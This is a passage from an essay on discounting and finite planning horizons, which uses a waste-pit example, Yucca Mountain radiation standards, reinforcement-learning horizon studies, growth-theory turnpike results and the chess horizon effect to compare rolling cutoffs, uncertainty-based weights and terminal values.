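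One can test whether an evaluator's weights represent a belief about survival by watching what she does after surviving for a while. If she believes in a hazard, she rescales the remaining weights. If she restarts the same non-exponential curve each day without any new evidence, a hazard can't be the whole explanation. The agent that Fedus and colleagues trained on Atari games did this, since it applied the same hyperbolic weights from every new situation.

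This test doesn't work for exponential weights. If the hazard is constant and the evaluator knows it, she learns nothing from surviving and uses the same curve every year, just as an impatient person does. We could tell the two apart only if they learned that the town was certain to last.

A rolling cutoff also restarts every year, so it can't be a coherent belief that the end will come at T. An engineer who believes that the town will end after year 100 should believe next year that 99 years remain, which means her horizon is fixed. With a rolling horizon, she would have to be certain today that nobody will live in the town in year 101, and certain next year that somebody will. She would have no evidence to justify the change, because she would have learned only that the town survived another year, and she was already sure that it would.

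She might revise the date after news, for instance that a government had extended the life of a power station the town depends on. But if she expects such news every year, she doesn't now believe that the town will end after year 100. She might defend a rolling cutoff as a limit on what she can predict or calculate, but not as a forecast that the town will end.

### Three planners with the same stock

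In one kind of problem, a rolling horizon produces exactly the same behaviour as a discount rate. Suppose a town lives off a stock of 100 units that never grows, and each extra unit that people consume in a year does them less good than the one before.

The first planner has a fixed horizon of 50 years and doesn't discount. Equal shares give the highest total, so the town consumes 2 units a year and has nothing left after year 50.

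The second planner has a rolling horizon of 50 years. In the first year, she also divides the stock by 50 and allows 2 units. In the second year, 98 units remain and her horizon is again 50 years away, so she allows 98/50, or 1.96 units. Each year the town consumes one-fiftieth of what is left.

The third planner has no horizon. She discounts welfare exponentially and measures it by the logarithm of consumption, which means that η is 1. She does best when the weight times the marginal utility of consumption is the same in every year, because otherwise she could gain by moving some consumption to another year. (Halevy uses the same condition, with the chance of survival as an extra factor.) For a logarithm, marginal utility is 1/c, so γ^t/c must be constant, and consumption must shrink by the factor γ each year. If the town starts with c₀, it consumes c₀/(1 − γ) in all. Setting this equal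 to 100 gives

c₀ = 100(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.98, that is 2 units, or one-fiftieth of the stock. The next year she faces the same problem with a smaller stock and again allows one-fiftieth.

| Planner | Consumed in year 1 | In year 50 | In year 51 | In year 101 | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50-year horizon | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rolling 50-year horizon | 2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 36 |
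| Exponential, γ = 0.98, η = 1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 36 |

No one could tell the second planner from the third by the town's consumption alone. The people of year 101 get 13 percent as much as the people of year 1, although the second planner weights every year within her horizon equally. Consumption declines because each year's planner counts her own year and leaves out everyone more than 49 years ahead.

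The match depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 2, marginal utility is 1/c², and consumption under exponential weights shrinks by the square root of γ each year. To shrink by 2 percent, it needs a γ of 0.98², or about 0.96. The rolling planner's behaviour stays the same, because equal shares are still best within her horizon. But the discounter is now more reluctant to let consumption fall, so it takes heavier discounting to make her do it. In general, the γ that matches a rolling horizon of T years is

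γ = (1 − 1/T)^η

The Ramsey formula gives the same answer. The stock earns nothing, so the consumption discount rate is zero. With consumption growth g at about −2 percent a year, δ must be about 2 percent if η is 1 and about 4 percent if η is 2.

With logarithmic utility, a planner consumes a share equal to 1 divided by her total weight, so the match is exact when both totals are 50. Over an endless future, the original hyperbolic weights add up to infinity and the share is zero, so a planner who used them could never justify consuming anything.

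The second and third planners act alike but expect different things. In year 1, the rolling planner intends the town to consume 2 units in year 50, but it will actually get 0.74. The exponential planner predicts 0.74 from the start. If the first rolling planner could bind her successors, they would have to follow the fixed plan, and the people after year 50 would get nothing. Later people therefore benefit from her inconsistency. If she foresaw what her successors would do but could not bind them, she would still let the town consume one-fiftieth of the stock when η is 1, because each later year's welfare would be the logarithm of the stock she leaves plus a number that depends only on her successors' shares. Those shares therefore don't affect her choice.

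The two planners would still disagree about the waste pit. With γ at 0.98, the poisoned well in year 120 counts for about 89 units, and the exponential planner buys the expensive lining. The rolling planner gives the well no weight until year 71, so she buys the cheap one.

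## Discounting because the future is hard to predict

An engineer could defend a rolling 100-year horizon by saying that she cannot forecast any further. She can accept that people may well be living in the town in year 120 without knowing what will happen to them.

Parfit calls this defence the Argument from Probability, and he and Tyler Cowen repeated his reply to it in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). He thinks the argument confuses two questions: whether predictions about the further future are less likely to be correct, and whether an effect, if correctly predicted, matters less because of its date. The answer to the first is often yes, but that is no reason to answer yes to the second.

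His example is radiation escaping from nuclear waste. At a discount rate of 5 percent, he says, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. If radiation escaped next year, we would have no adequate defence, but within four centuries somebody may invent a countermeasure or a medical remedy. A very optimistic person might think that an escape in 400 years is a billion times less likely to kill anyone. She could then reasonably ignore it, because deaths that never occur don't matter. But her optimism would give her no grounds for saying that the deaths matter a billion times less if they do occur.

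The figure of a billion is slightly wrong. Discounting at 5 percent a year for 400 years reduces a weight by a factor of 1.05^400, or about 300 million. Reaching a billion would take about 425 years at the same rate, or a rate of about 5.3 percent over 400 years. The argument works just as well with 300 million.

Parfit's general objections to a time-based discount rate also apply to discounting for uncertainty. He thinks the more serious objection is that uncertainty corresponds only roughly to time. Predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year, and some become more reliable. The engineer may not know whether a steel drum in the pit will have rusted through by year 20, but she can be almost certain that it will have by year 500.

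Doubt about whether a future harm will happen can also stop growing. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a remedy for radiation sickness is possible, and that if it is, researchers have a 5 percent chance of finding it each year. After 400 years they will almost certainly have found it if it exists, but there is still a 10 percent chance that it doesn't. A leak at that point that would kill a billion people without a remedy would therefore cause an expected 100 million deaths. A discount rate of 5 percent a year would count the billion deaths as about three.

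*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* replies to Parfit by defending a positive discount rate on welfare as an allowance for "model-independent outcomes". These are events outside an analyst's model, such as extinction, that could make its predictions irrelevant. The resulting rates tend to be lower than those that describe how people behave. Discounting this way is a reasonable shortcut for a danger that threatens every predicted effect equally and at a steady rate. It doesn't cover doubts about one particular effect, such as whether a remedy exists or a drum has rusted.

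Doubts of that second kind can even give later harm more weight. Hellweg and colleagues point out that new technology might prevent the damage from a late emission, but that the emission might also harm more people if the population grows. They would model these possibilities in separate scenarios, because such changes seldom follow the exponential curve that a constant discount rate requires.

### Pulling a forecast towards the average

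Doubt about the size of a harm does not by itself reduce the expected harm. Suppose a hydrologist thinks the poisoned well is equally likely to reduce welfare by 500 or 1,500 units. The expected loss is 1,000. If she becomes less sure and thinks losses of 0 and 2,000 are equally likely, the expected loss is still 1,000. An evaluator who ranks options by expected value, as Greaves does in her survey, would give the well the same weight in both cases.

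This assumes that the hydrologist has already taken everything she knows into account. If 1,000 is only a raw reading from a few soil samples, the engineer should move it towards the average for old pits, even if the method errs upwards as often as downwards. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage towards a prior. If most old pits do little harm and extremely harmful ones are rare, a very high reading probably comes from a moderately harmful pit and an upward error.

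Let μ be the average effect of such pits and σ² the variance of their effects, which measures how widely they differ. Let s be the reading and v the variance of its error. If both the effects and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is an average of μ and s in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance. That gives

estimate = μ + D(s − μ), where D = σ²/(σ² + v)

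D is 1 when there is no error, so the engineer accepts the reading. D is one-half when the error varies as much as the pits do, and it approaches zero as the error grows.

Forecasts usually get worse with distance. If every additional year adds an independent error of the same typical size, the variance of the total error grows in proportion to time, because the variances of independent errors add up. Writing v as ασ²t gives

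D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

This is the same hyperbolic weight function, with α in place of k. If α is 0.05 a year, D is again one-seventh in year 120. If the average pit does no net harm, a forecast loss of 1,000 units then shrinks to 143.

But D multiplies the gap between the forecast and the average, which equals the forecast harm only when the average is zero. If pits of this kind typically cause a loss of 300 units, the forecast of 1,000 shrinks to 400. If she had instead forecast a loss of only 50 units from her samples, the same correction would raise the estimate to 264, and the less she trusted her samples, the closer the estimate would rise to 300.

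This correction, like a hazard, applies only once, so a figure the hydrologist has already compared with the record of other pits doesn't need to be shrunk again.

### Patient agents who seem impatient

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) uses this formula to explain why people often act as if they cared less about later rewards. The agents in its model care equally about welfare at every date. They estimate the value of a future event by imagining it, with an error that averages zero but varies more for distant events, and then combine the estimate with a prior. On average, an event worth u seems to them to be worth μ + D(t)(u − μ). When μ is zero, this is D(t)u, the value an impatient person with weights D(t) would assign to the event.

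A researcher who watched these agents choose and assumed they knew what each option was worth would conclude that D(t) was their discount function. Gabaix and Laibson prove this for a "confused social scientist" who fits a standard statistical model to the choices.

The apparent discount rate falls with distance into the future whenever the error variance grows steadily or at a slowing pace. For the rate to stay constant, giving exponential weights, the error variance must grow exponentially, as (1/γ^t − 1)σ², where σ² is the prior variance. With γ at 0.99, the error variance would be 1.7 times the prior variance in year 100 and 151 times in year 500. Gabaix and Laibson regard the assumptions needed for exponential weights as heroic.

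A hard cutoff needs even stranger assumptions. D is 1 only when a forecast has no error, and 0 only when the error is infinite. To justify her weights this way, the engineer would have to foresee everything perfectly through year 100 and nothing in year 101. The average effect after year 100 would also have to be zero.

Gabaix and Laibson give an example in which the prior average is 1 rather than zero, and α is 0.1. A future event that is really worth 3 then seems less valuable the further away it is, as under ordinary discounting. But an event worth one-half seems more valuable with distance, and one worth −1 seems neutral ten periods ahead and beneficial beyond that. They give several reasons why the average will often be close to zero, including that good and bad events are both common, and that a pleasant option uses time or money that could have gone to something else. These reasons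 are plausible for everyday choices but don't fit old waste pits, whose effects on wells are harmful more often than beneficial.

Another of their examples shows why such behaviour need not reflect a lack of concern. A driver sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would mean a loss of 4 units, and steering around it would mean a loss of 2. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1 and a variance of 1, and the error in judging one from far away has a variance of 9. D is therefore one-tenth, and drivers in her position will on average expect a loss of 1.3, which is less than the loss from steering. She drives on and hits the pothole. Her choice was reasonable given what she could see, and it does not show that she cared less about the jolt because it was a few seconds away.

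Some experimental results fit this account. In a study by Blanchard and Hayden that Gabaix and Laibson cite, monkeys facing abstract choices on a screen acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent a second. In a foraging task with the same timing, the same monkeys hardly discounted at all. In another experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing a chore between now and later chose more patiently. A fixed preference for earlier rewards would not explain these differences. But Gabaix and Laibson expect ordinary discounting to contribute to impatience as well.

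The account also explains a rolling horizon better than a belief that the town will end does. Year 101 is harder to foresee today than it will be next year, so an evaluator can reasonably give more weight to her forecast of it as it approaches. Gabaix and Laibson's agents change their minds in this way and don't want to prevent it, because they do so only when they can forecast better.

Gabaix and Laibson say that this kind of discounting "does not have normative import", because it would disappear if people were fully informed. If the engineer learned for certain that the leak would cost 1,000 units, D would be 1 in both year 20 and year 120, and she would pass the test in which only the date changes.

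### When nothing favours either option

If a forecast contains no information, the best estimate is the prior average. So uncertainty justifies giving zero weight to everything after T only if the tail difference, L, has an expected value of zero. Ignoring a small expected difference may still be harmless if it cannot reverse the early ranking. An evaluator can be very unsure about L and still have reason to expect it to be negative, so not knowing which option will turn out better is not enough to justify zero weight.

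In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore tried to supply the missing premise. He thought the right act is the one with the best total consequences, however late they come, and he admitted that we know almost nothing about the distant ones. He saw that this ignorance justifies choosing by the foreseeable effects only if we can also show that later effects are unlikely to reverse the comparison.

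Moore tentatively suggested a reason to think so. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever act we chose. An act at first makes a marked change nearby, and later makes only slight changes over a wide area. Most great benefits and harms are marked changes, so the later differences between two acts will probably be too small to outweigh an obvious difference in their early effects. This is a factual claim about L, and it gives later welfare no less weight than earlier welfare. It may well be true of a spilt drink, but it is false of the landfill slag, which leaks most after about 1,000 years.

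James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), argues that the effects of many ordinary acts do not fade, because these acts influence who is born. If a couple conceives slightly later, they will have a different child, who will have different descendants. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler. Sparing her contributes to millions of deaths some two thousand years later, which no one could have foreseen.

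Lenman also doubts that our ignorance of such unforeseen effects entitles us to assume that they cancel out. Even if they do cancel in expectation, he thinks the foreseeable effects give us very weak guidance. Suppose the cheap lining caused no leak and its only known effect was to save 1 unit, but choosing it was equally likely to raise or lower later welfare by a million units. The cheap lining would be better in expectation but would have only an even chance of turning out better. Lenman counts this against making consequences the basis of morality. A defender of expected value can accept that the chance is even and reply that saving 1 unit is still a reason to choose the cheap lining if there is no reason against it.

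In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves replies by separating two situations. In the first, someone decides whether to help a stranger across the road. Either choice might set off a chain of events that ends in a disaster centuries later, and each such possibility for one choice has an equally plausible counterpart for the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is reasonable to treat the unforeseen effects as cancelling out. The expected tail difference is then zero, and Moore's conclusion holds even though the effects never fade.

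In what she calls complex cluelessness, the reasons on each side are specific and are not symmetrical. Preventing deaths from malaria, for instance, may make later populations larger or smaller, and either could be good or bad for the people who live then. There is evidence on each question, but it doesn't settle how to weigh them together.

The same could happen to the town. A better lining might persuade people that the ground is safe to build on, which would put more of them at risk if the lining failed, or it might start a habit of careful maintenance. If reasonable estimates of the net effect ran from −200 to +300 units, an engineer who left it out would be assuming it is zero without an argument for that value.

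Even a slight imbalance may matter because so much is at stake later. Tarsney writes in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the case for prioritizing the far future starts from the observation that it contains much more potential value and disvalue than the near future. Suppose a town could enjoy 10,000 units of welfare a year for a million years. An option that raised the chance of this by one in a billion would be worth 10 units, ten times what the cheap lining saves. But nobody can reliably estimate a probability that small, so the same arithmetic could support almost any choice.

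The poisoned well raises neither problem. The engineer has evidence of a leak under one lining and none under the other, so the known effects do not cancel.

### The 10,000-year limit at Yucca Mountain

When the US government planned a nuclear waste repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, it had to decide how far ahead it could judge a leak. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required the Department of Energy to show that, for 10,000 years, a hypothetical person living nearby would probably receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the site. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The department also had to calculate and publish the highest dose after 10,000 years, but no limit applied to that dose.

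Congress had told the EPA to base its standards on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In its 1995 report, the academy found no scientific basis for a limit of 10,000 years. It judged that analysts could assess most of the site's physical and geological behaviour for about a million years, and it warned that the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal. But it thought they could extrapolate human activity for only decades or, at most, a few hundred years.

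So neither of the academy's limits on prediction falls at 10,000 years. The EPA had also removed most of the uncertainty about people by requiring the Department of Energy to hold society, human biology and technology constant in its calculations, while varying the geology, water flow and climate. Analysts who assume that people in year 50,000 will live as people do today cannot cite the difficulty of predicting human behaviour as a reason to stop at year 10,000.

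The EPA had other reasons for the 10,000-year limit. It doubted that models could give meaningful results over hundreds of thousands of years, it already used the same limit for other long-lived hazardous waste, and it thought a shorter period would focus attention on the design of the repository, which people can control. These reasons support the limit as a procedure, but none of them implies that a later cancer matters less.

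Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year limit because the law required standards "based upon and consistent with" the academy's advice, which the EPA had rejected. The court did not rule on what we owe to later generations. It told the EPA to revise the standard or ask Congress for permission to depart from the advice, and suggested that the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted the standard for policy reasons.

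The replacement, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), keeps the annual limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and adds an annual limit of 100 millirem from then until a million years after disposal. The agency explained that uncertainty had been its overriding reason for the original cutoff. It still held that nobody can be as confident in projections for a million years as in projections for 10,000.

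The new rule protects later people far better than exponential discounting would. The permitted dose is 6.7 times as high after year 10,000, so, loosely speaking, a later dose counts for 15 percent as much as an earlier one. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a dose 10,000 years from now would count for less than one part in 10^43 of a dose today.

But the rule still fails the test of changing only the date. A yearly dose of 50 millirem would break the limit in year 9,000 and meet it in year 20,000, even if both forecasts were equally certain. Forecasts of the site also do not suddenly get worse in year 10,000. The EPA quotes the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body that advises on safe doses, as suggesting that decision-makers could give less weight to doses in the distant future because of growing uncertainty. Parfit's distinction applies here, because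 uncertainty makes a dose harder to predict but no less harmful to the person who receives it.

The EPA also had to decide how to summarise uncertain projections. In 2005 it proposed a later limit of 350 millirem and wanted to compare it with the median projection, the middle one when ranked by dose. The final rule uses the mean. Suppose 90 out of 100 equally likely projections give a yearly dose of 10 millirem and the other 10 give 2,000. The median is 10, well within either limit, but the mean is 209, more than twice the final limit. The median would be the same if the ten worst projections were a hundred times worse. The EPA had reasonably worried that a few extreme results, perhaps produced by overly cautious assumptions, could dominate the mean. But correcting those assumptions would address the problem directly, while using the median hides real small chances of great harm along with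 the exaggerated ones.

Yucca Mountain also supports Parfit's claim that some predictions become more certain with time. According to the EPA, general corrosion of the metal barriers around the waste is certain to occur, but it matters less in the first 10,000 years than later, when it becomes a significant cause of failure. A 10,000-year cutoff would leave out much of the damage from one of the most predictable processes at the site.

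### Shorter plans from poor models

Experiments in reinforcement learning show that ignoring the distant future can lead to better results, even when those results are measured over the long term. Programmers had often shortened a program's horizon to save computing time, and they usually expected worse plans as a result. In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this expectation is correct when the program has an exact model of its world. When the program has to estimate the model from data, a shorter horizon can produce a better plan than the true horizon.

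This can happen because a planner picks the plan that looks best, and errors can make a plan look better than it is. Suppose a program compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 units. The plan it picks will, on average, look about 25 units better than it is. A longer horizon gives the program more distinct plans to choose from and more steps at which its model can be wrong.

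But a short horizon also leaves out rewards that will arrive. Jiang and colleagues shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor, γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and the true γ is 0.99, a program that plans with 0.9 can lose up to 100 − 10 = 90 units by undervaluing later rewards. The best planning horizon balances this loss against the loss from errors in the model. *POMRL* (2022) notes that the loss from model errors vanishes as data grows without limit, which removes the advantage of a shorter horizon.

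Later work has found the same pattern. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that, in randomly generated problems, intermediate planning values of γ worked best and the best value rose as the program learned from more data. In *POMRL*'s experiments, the best horizon also lengthened when the program gave more weight to an accurate prior. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) supports shorter horizons, especially for programs that can observe only part of their situation.

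A single horizon may be too crude even for this purpose. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) had a program learn how quickly its model's errors built up around each state and plan further ahead where they built up slowly. The program learned more efficiently than the ones they compared it with. An engineer could similarly forecast the corrosion of the drums for centuries and the town's population for only a few decades.

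Most of these studies vary a discount factor, but *Certified World Models* (2026) tests a hard cutoff. In it, a program learned a model of Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that it has to swing upwards, and planned a fixed number of steps ahead before each move. For one version of the model, the calculated limit of reliable prediction was 82 steps. The program did best when it planned 41 steps ahead, and it never succeeded when it planned 164 steps or more. Using the calculated limit as the horizon worked, but not as well as tuning the horizon by trial and error. The study used one small simulated task, so the best horizon may not be half the calculated limit elsewhere.

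A faulty model does not always make long plans worse. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) bounds the loss for controllers that plan ahead, take one step and then plan again. Under its conditions, which also guarantee that the controller keeps the system stable, a small error in the model causes only a small loss, and a longer horizon does not require a more accurate model. Earlier bounds generally became worse as the horizon grew. The danger of a long plan therefore depends on whether the system magnifies small errors or the controller can correct them.

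Researchers who followed Jiang and colleagues ran experiments that measured how well a short-horizon plan does over the longer, true horizon. Their results therefore support a short horizon as a planning procedure while the model is poor. Collecting more data gives a programmer a reason to lengthen the horizon, unless the programmer thinks later rewards don't count.

A short horizon is less useful to the town than to these programs. A program that replans at every step can respond to a distant danger once it falls within the horizon, but the town may be unable to replace the lining once the waste is on top of it. The engineer is also comparing two linings, not thousands of plans, so she is less likely to choose one because a forecasting error made it look better than it is. If she distrusts her forecast of the leak, she can give it less weight instead of leaving it out.

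## What is counted at the horizon, and when the horizon does not matter

The engineer can stop forecasting year by year at year 100 and still count what happens afterwards. She only has to add a terminal value, a single figure that estimates all the welfare that will follow from the state the town is in by then. The value of a plan is then

value = u₀ + u₁ + … + u_T + F(s_T)

where s_T is the state at T and F(s_T) is the welfare she expects after it. A hard cutoff is the special case in which F is zero for every state.

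If F is exact, a one-year plan ranks the options the same way as a thousand-year plan, because F already includes whatever the longer plan would have counted in detail. An approximate F is often good enough, since the tail affects the ranking only where it differs between options. If every estimate is within e units of the truth, the option she picks is at most 2e worse than the best one, because she can overrate her choice by at most e and underrate the best option by at most e.

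At year 100, the cheap lining is twenty years from failing. If nobody will replace it, F is −1,000 and the cheap lining scores −999. If the town inspects its linings and would spend 5 units to replace this one in time, F is −5 and the score is −4. The expensive lining is still better, but in this case the choice hardly matters.

### An orchard in year 20

Suppose a town owns an orchard that will yield 2 units of welfare a year for 60 years. Until year 20, the town can cut down the trees and sell the timber for 30 units. After that, the wood is too old to sell. Nothing else will grow on the land.

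| | Years 1 to 20 | After year 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the orchard | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Fell it at the end of year 20 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A planner with a 20-year horizon and a terminal value of zero compares 40 from keeping the orchard with 70 from felling it, so she fells the trees. If she adds 80 for an orchard that is still standing at the horizon, she keeps it. Her estimate doesn't have to be accurate, since any figure above 30 leads to the same choice.

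She could also correct the mistake by looking further ahead. With a horizon of more than 35 years, the fruit she counts after year 20 is worth more than the timber, and she keeps the orchard even if her terminal value is zero. So a planner can avoid the error either by estimating the value of what comes after T or by making T long enough. Economists have studied both remedies.

### Capital for the people after the plan

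A national plan that counts consumption only up to year T gives no reason to build a factory just before T, because the factory's output would come too late to count. Porter compares such investment to "last rites for an atheist" in *Terminal-Year Investment In Finite-Horizon Planning Models*.

The development economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty worked on this problem in the 1960s. According to *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan* (Dutta, 1991), he accepted the theoretical case for an infinite horizon. Pigou and Rawls had made that case on moral grounds, objecting that a finite horizon is biased against future generations' consumption. But Chakravarty thought planners knew too little about distant technology and tastes, and that politics also favoured shorter plans. For practical work he recommended a finite horizon with a required final stock of capital, so that people living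 after the horizon would inherit something to live on. *A Study on the Problem of Optimum Economic Growth* (Bandyopadhyay, 1975) calls such a plan a "surrogate" for one with an infinite horizon.

A required stock is a crude terminal value because it rules out any plan that leaves less than the requirement and gives no credit for leaving more. As Groth (2017) shows in *Optimal capital accumulation*, a set of lecture notes, the best plan then leaves exactly the required amount, unless people have so much that consuming the surplus would do them no good. The requirement is closer to a rule about what one generation owes the next than to a weight on later welfare, and how well it protects later people depends entirely on how large it is.

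That figure is hard to choose. Planners commonly tied the last year's investment to that year's output, but Porter found that their formulas were varied and arbitrary, and that the choice of formula could determine whether a plan looked feasible. He also concluded that generally accepted criteria do little to narrow the choice. According to Bandyopadhyay, Kenneth Arrow held that any choice of horizon and final stock is bound to be arbitrary because no one can combine individual preferences into a complete social ranking.

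The choice of horizon and final capital stock would matter less if early decisions hardly depended on it. Chakravarty calculated optimal plans for a simple economy in which output was proportional to capital, and found that early consumption depended a good deal on the length of the horizon but less on the required final stock. In 1966 Maneschi used the same model with other parameter values and overturned the finding about the final stock.

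A small example shows how both results are possible. Suppose a town has 100 units of capital, and whatever people don't consume grows by a fixed percentage each year. The planner measures welfare by the logarithm of consumption, doesn't discount, and plans for 50 years. Let b be the yearly growth factor and a the required final stock. To have a units in year 50, the town must set aside a/b^50 today, and the first year gets one-fiftieth of the rest:

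c₀ = (100 − a/b^50)/50

With no requirement on final capital, people consume 2 units in the first year. If the town must end with 100 units and capital grows by 5 percent a year, it must set aside only 8.7 units, and first-year consumption falls only to 1.83. If capital grows by 1 percent, it must set aside 61 units, and first-year consumption falls to 0.78. The requirement therefore reduces first-year consumption much more when capital grows slowly. Doubling the horizon to 100 years, with no requirement, halves first-year consumption at either growth rate.

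### Early choices that stop changing

Calculations like these could not show how an economy behaves in general, but in 1971 William Brock proved a general result for economies with a single good, and in 1983 Tapan Mitra proved it under weaker assumptions. In Dutta's account of the theorem, production must be continuous, with no output without input and no increasing returns to scale, and each extra unit of consumption must do less good than the one before. Technology and tastes may change over time.

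Under these conditions, a longer horizon leads the planner to invest more in every year of the original plan. A planner with a horizon of T + 1 wants some capital left at T, so she behaves like someone with a horizon of T and a higher required stock. But the town can't invest more than it has, so investment in any given year must approach a limit as the horizon lengthens. For any number of early years and any margin of error, there is some T beyond which all longer horizons give the same early choices within that margin. This is true for any required stock at T below a certain level, including zero.

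Suppose a town divides each harvest between bread and seed, and the next harvest is proportional to the square root of the seed. The planner again measures welfare by the logarithm of consumption and doesn't discount. If this is the last year of her plan, she sows nothing. Otherwise, sowing 1 percent more seed raises the next harvest by about half a percent, the one after by a quarter of a percent, and so on. The best ratio of seed to bread is the sum of these effects, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, with one term for each later harvest in her plan.

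| Years in the plan | Seed per unit of bread | Share of the first harvest sown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33.3 percent |
| 3 | 0.75 | 42.9 percent |
| 5 | 0.94 | 48.4 percent |
| 10 | 0.998 | 49.95 percent |
| No end | 1 | 50 percent |

With a ten-year plan and a terminal value of zero, the planner gives no weight to anyone after year 10, but in the first year she sows almost exactly what she would sow if she counted everyone who will ever live. If her horizon is fixed, the town sows nothing in year 10 and has no bread in year 11, whereas with a rolling horizon it sows 49.95 percent of every harvest.

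A planner with no horizon who discounts welfare exponentially would sow a share of γ/2, so the rolling planner acts as if her γ were 0.999, a discount rate of about 0.1 percent a year, the same as the Stern Review's. With the stock that never grows, the same ten-year rolling horizon corresponds to a γ of 0.9. The horizon does far less harm on the farm because the effect of this year's seed halves with every harvest, so hardly any of it comes after year 10.

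Brock and Mitra also showed that the early choices in finite plans approach those of an optimal endless plan as T grows, if such a plan exists. Because an endless undiscounted total may be infinite, they used a weaker standard, under which an endless plan is optimal if no rival's running total stays ahead of its own by any fixed amount in the long run. Mitra and Ray later proved a weaker version of the result about early choices that allows increasing returns in production.

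Bandyopadhyay quotes the economist David Gale, who compared the use of a distant reference point to steering a ship on a long voyage. The helmsman needs a point on the horizon only to set his present course, and he knows that the weather will change and force him to choose another before he gets there.

The capital stock a planner requires at the end also tends to affect mainly the last stretch of a long plan. Groth states a "turnpike" theorem to this effect. If T is large, the best path from any starting stock to any final one keeps capital close to one particular level most of the time, just as a driver may save time by going out of her way to use a turnpike, a kind of highway.

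### When a longer horizon does not help

Brock and Mitra's theorem doesn't specify how long T must be. Dutta points out that if the first three choices converged only with horizons of three million periods, the result would have little practical use. When he wrote, no general results existed on how fast the choices converge, and he expected the speed to depend heavily on the model. The speed varies widely even in the farm example. If the harvest rose almost in proportion to the seed, with a power of 0.95 instead of a square root, a planner with no horizon would sow 95 percent of each harvest. One with a ten-year horizon would sow 87.5 percent in the first year, and people that year would eat two and a half times as much as they should.

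The choices can also settle on something terrible as the horizon lengthens. When people live off a fixed stock of food, a longer plan means a smaller equal share for each year, and in the limit they eat nothing. Any plan that lets them eat is better than that. But however slowly they use up the stock, they could do better by spreading it over more years, so there is no best endless plan for the finite plans to approach.

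With several goods, lengthening a finite horizon may not lead a planner to the best endless plan, even when one exists. Dutta's example amounts to a choice between two investments. One pays 1 unit a year for ever. The other pays nothing until the town cashes it in, which it can do only once, for slightly more than the first would have paid by then. A planner with a horizon of 50 years chooses the second and cashes it in at year 50, and a planner with a horizon of 5,000 years does the same at year 5,000. But whenever the town cashes in, the total from the yearly payments soon overtakes the lump sum, so the first investment is the best endless plan. Every planner with a finite horizon and a terminal value of zero makes the wrong choice, because the loss always comes just after the horizon. A planner whose terminal value included the right to all later payments would choose correctly with any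 horizon.

In another of Dutta's examples, the right first decision depends on whether T is odd or even. The town can exchange two goods for each other only at the start. One is useful only in odd years and the other only in even years, and each is worth more every time it is useful. The planner puts everything into whichever good will be useful in the last year, so adding a year to the plan reverses her first decision, however long the plan already is.

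Dutta proves that average welfare per year depends little on the horizon once the horizon is long enough, even with several goods. The result requires, among other conditions, that technology and tastes settle down over time. But averaging over a very long period can make almost any harm look small. The poisoned well does 1,000 units of harm, which is only 0.1 units a year over 10,000 years and 0.001 over a million.

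*Sufficient Conditions for Optimality in an Infinite Horizon Development Plan*, a 1970 paper in *Econometrica*, gives conditions under which a plan for T periods is identical to the first T periods of an endless one, and describes several of them as restrictive. Discounting makes it easier to prove that finite plans converge to endless ones. Dutta says an early result by Roy Radner depends on discounting because it makes the distant future relatively unimportant. That result therefore doesn't help a planner who rejects discounting.

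### Losses that a chess program pushes out of sight

Chess programs usually have to stop looking ahead before the game ends. At each position where the search stops, the program uses a formula to estimate who is winning, for example by counting the pieces on each side. This estimate is a terminal value. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) points out that anything the formula doesn't detect "does not exist as far as the program is concerned". In his example, a count of the pieces scores a position as even because both sides have equal material, although one side is about to capture the other's queen.

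Berliner had named the resulting errors the "horizon effect" a year earlier, in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Its best-known form is a delaying move. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* recounts an example from his thesis in which Black's pawns are bound to capture a white bishop. Any human player can see this at once, but an early program could look only about three half-moves (single turns by one player) ahead.

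Suppose the program counts a bishop as 3 points and a pawn as 1. If it plays normally, it loses the bishop within the three half-moves it searches, so it scores the line at −3. If it first gives up a pawn that Black has to capture, it loses the bishop on the fourth half-move, which is beyond its search. The search then counts only the lost pawn and scores the line at −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn and still loses the bishop, for a total of −4. In a 1992 passage quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, Tony Marsland still described such delaying moves as an unresolved defect of chess programs.

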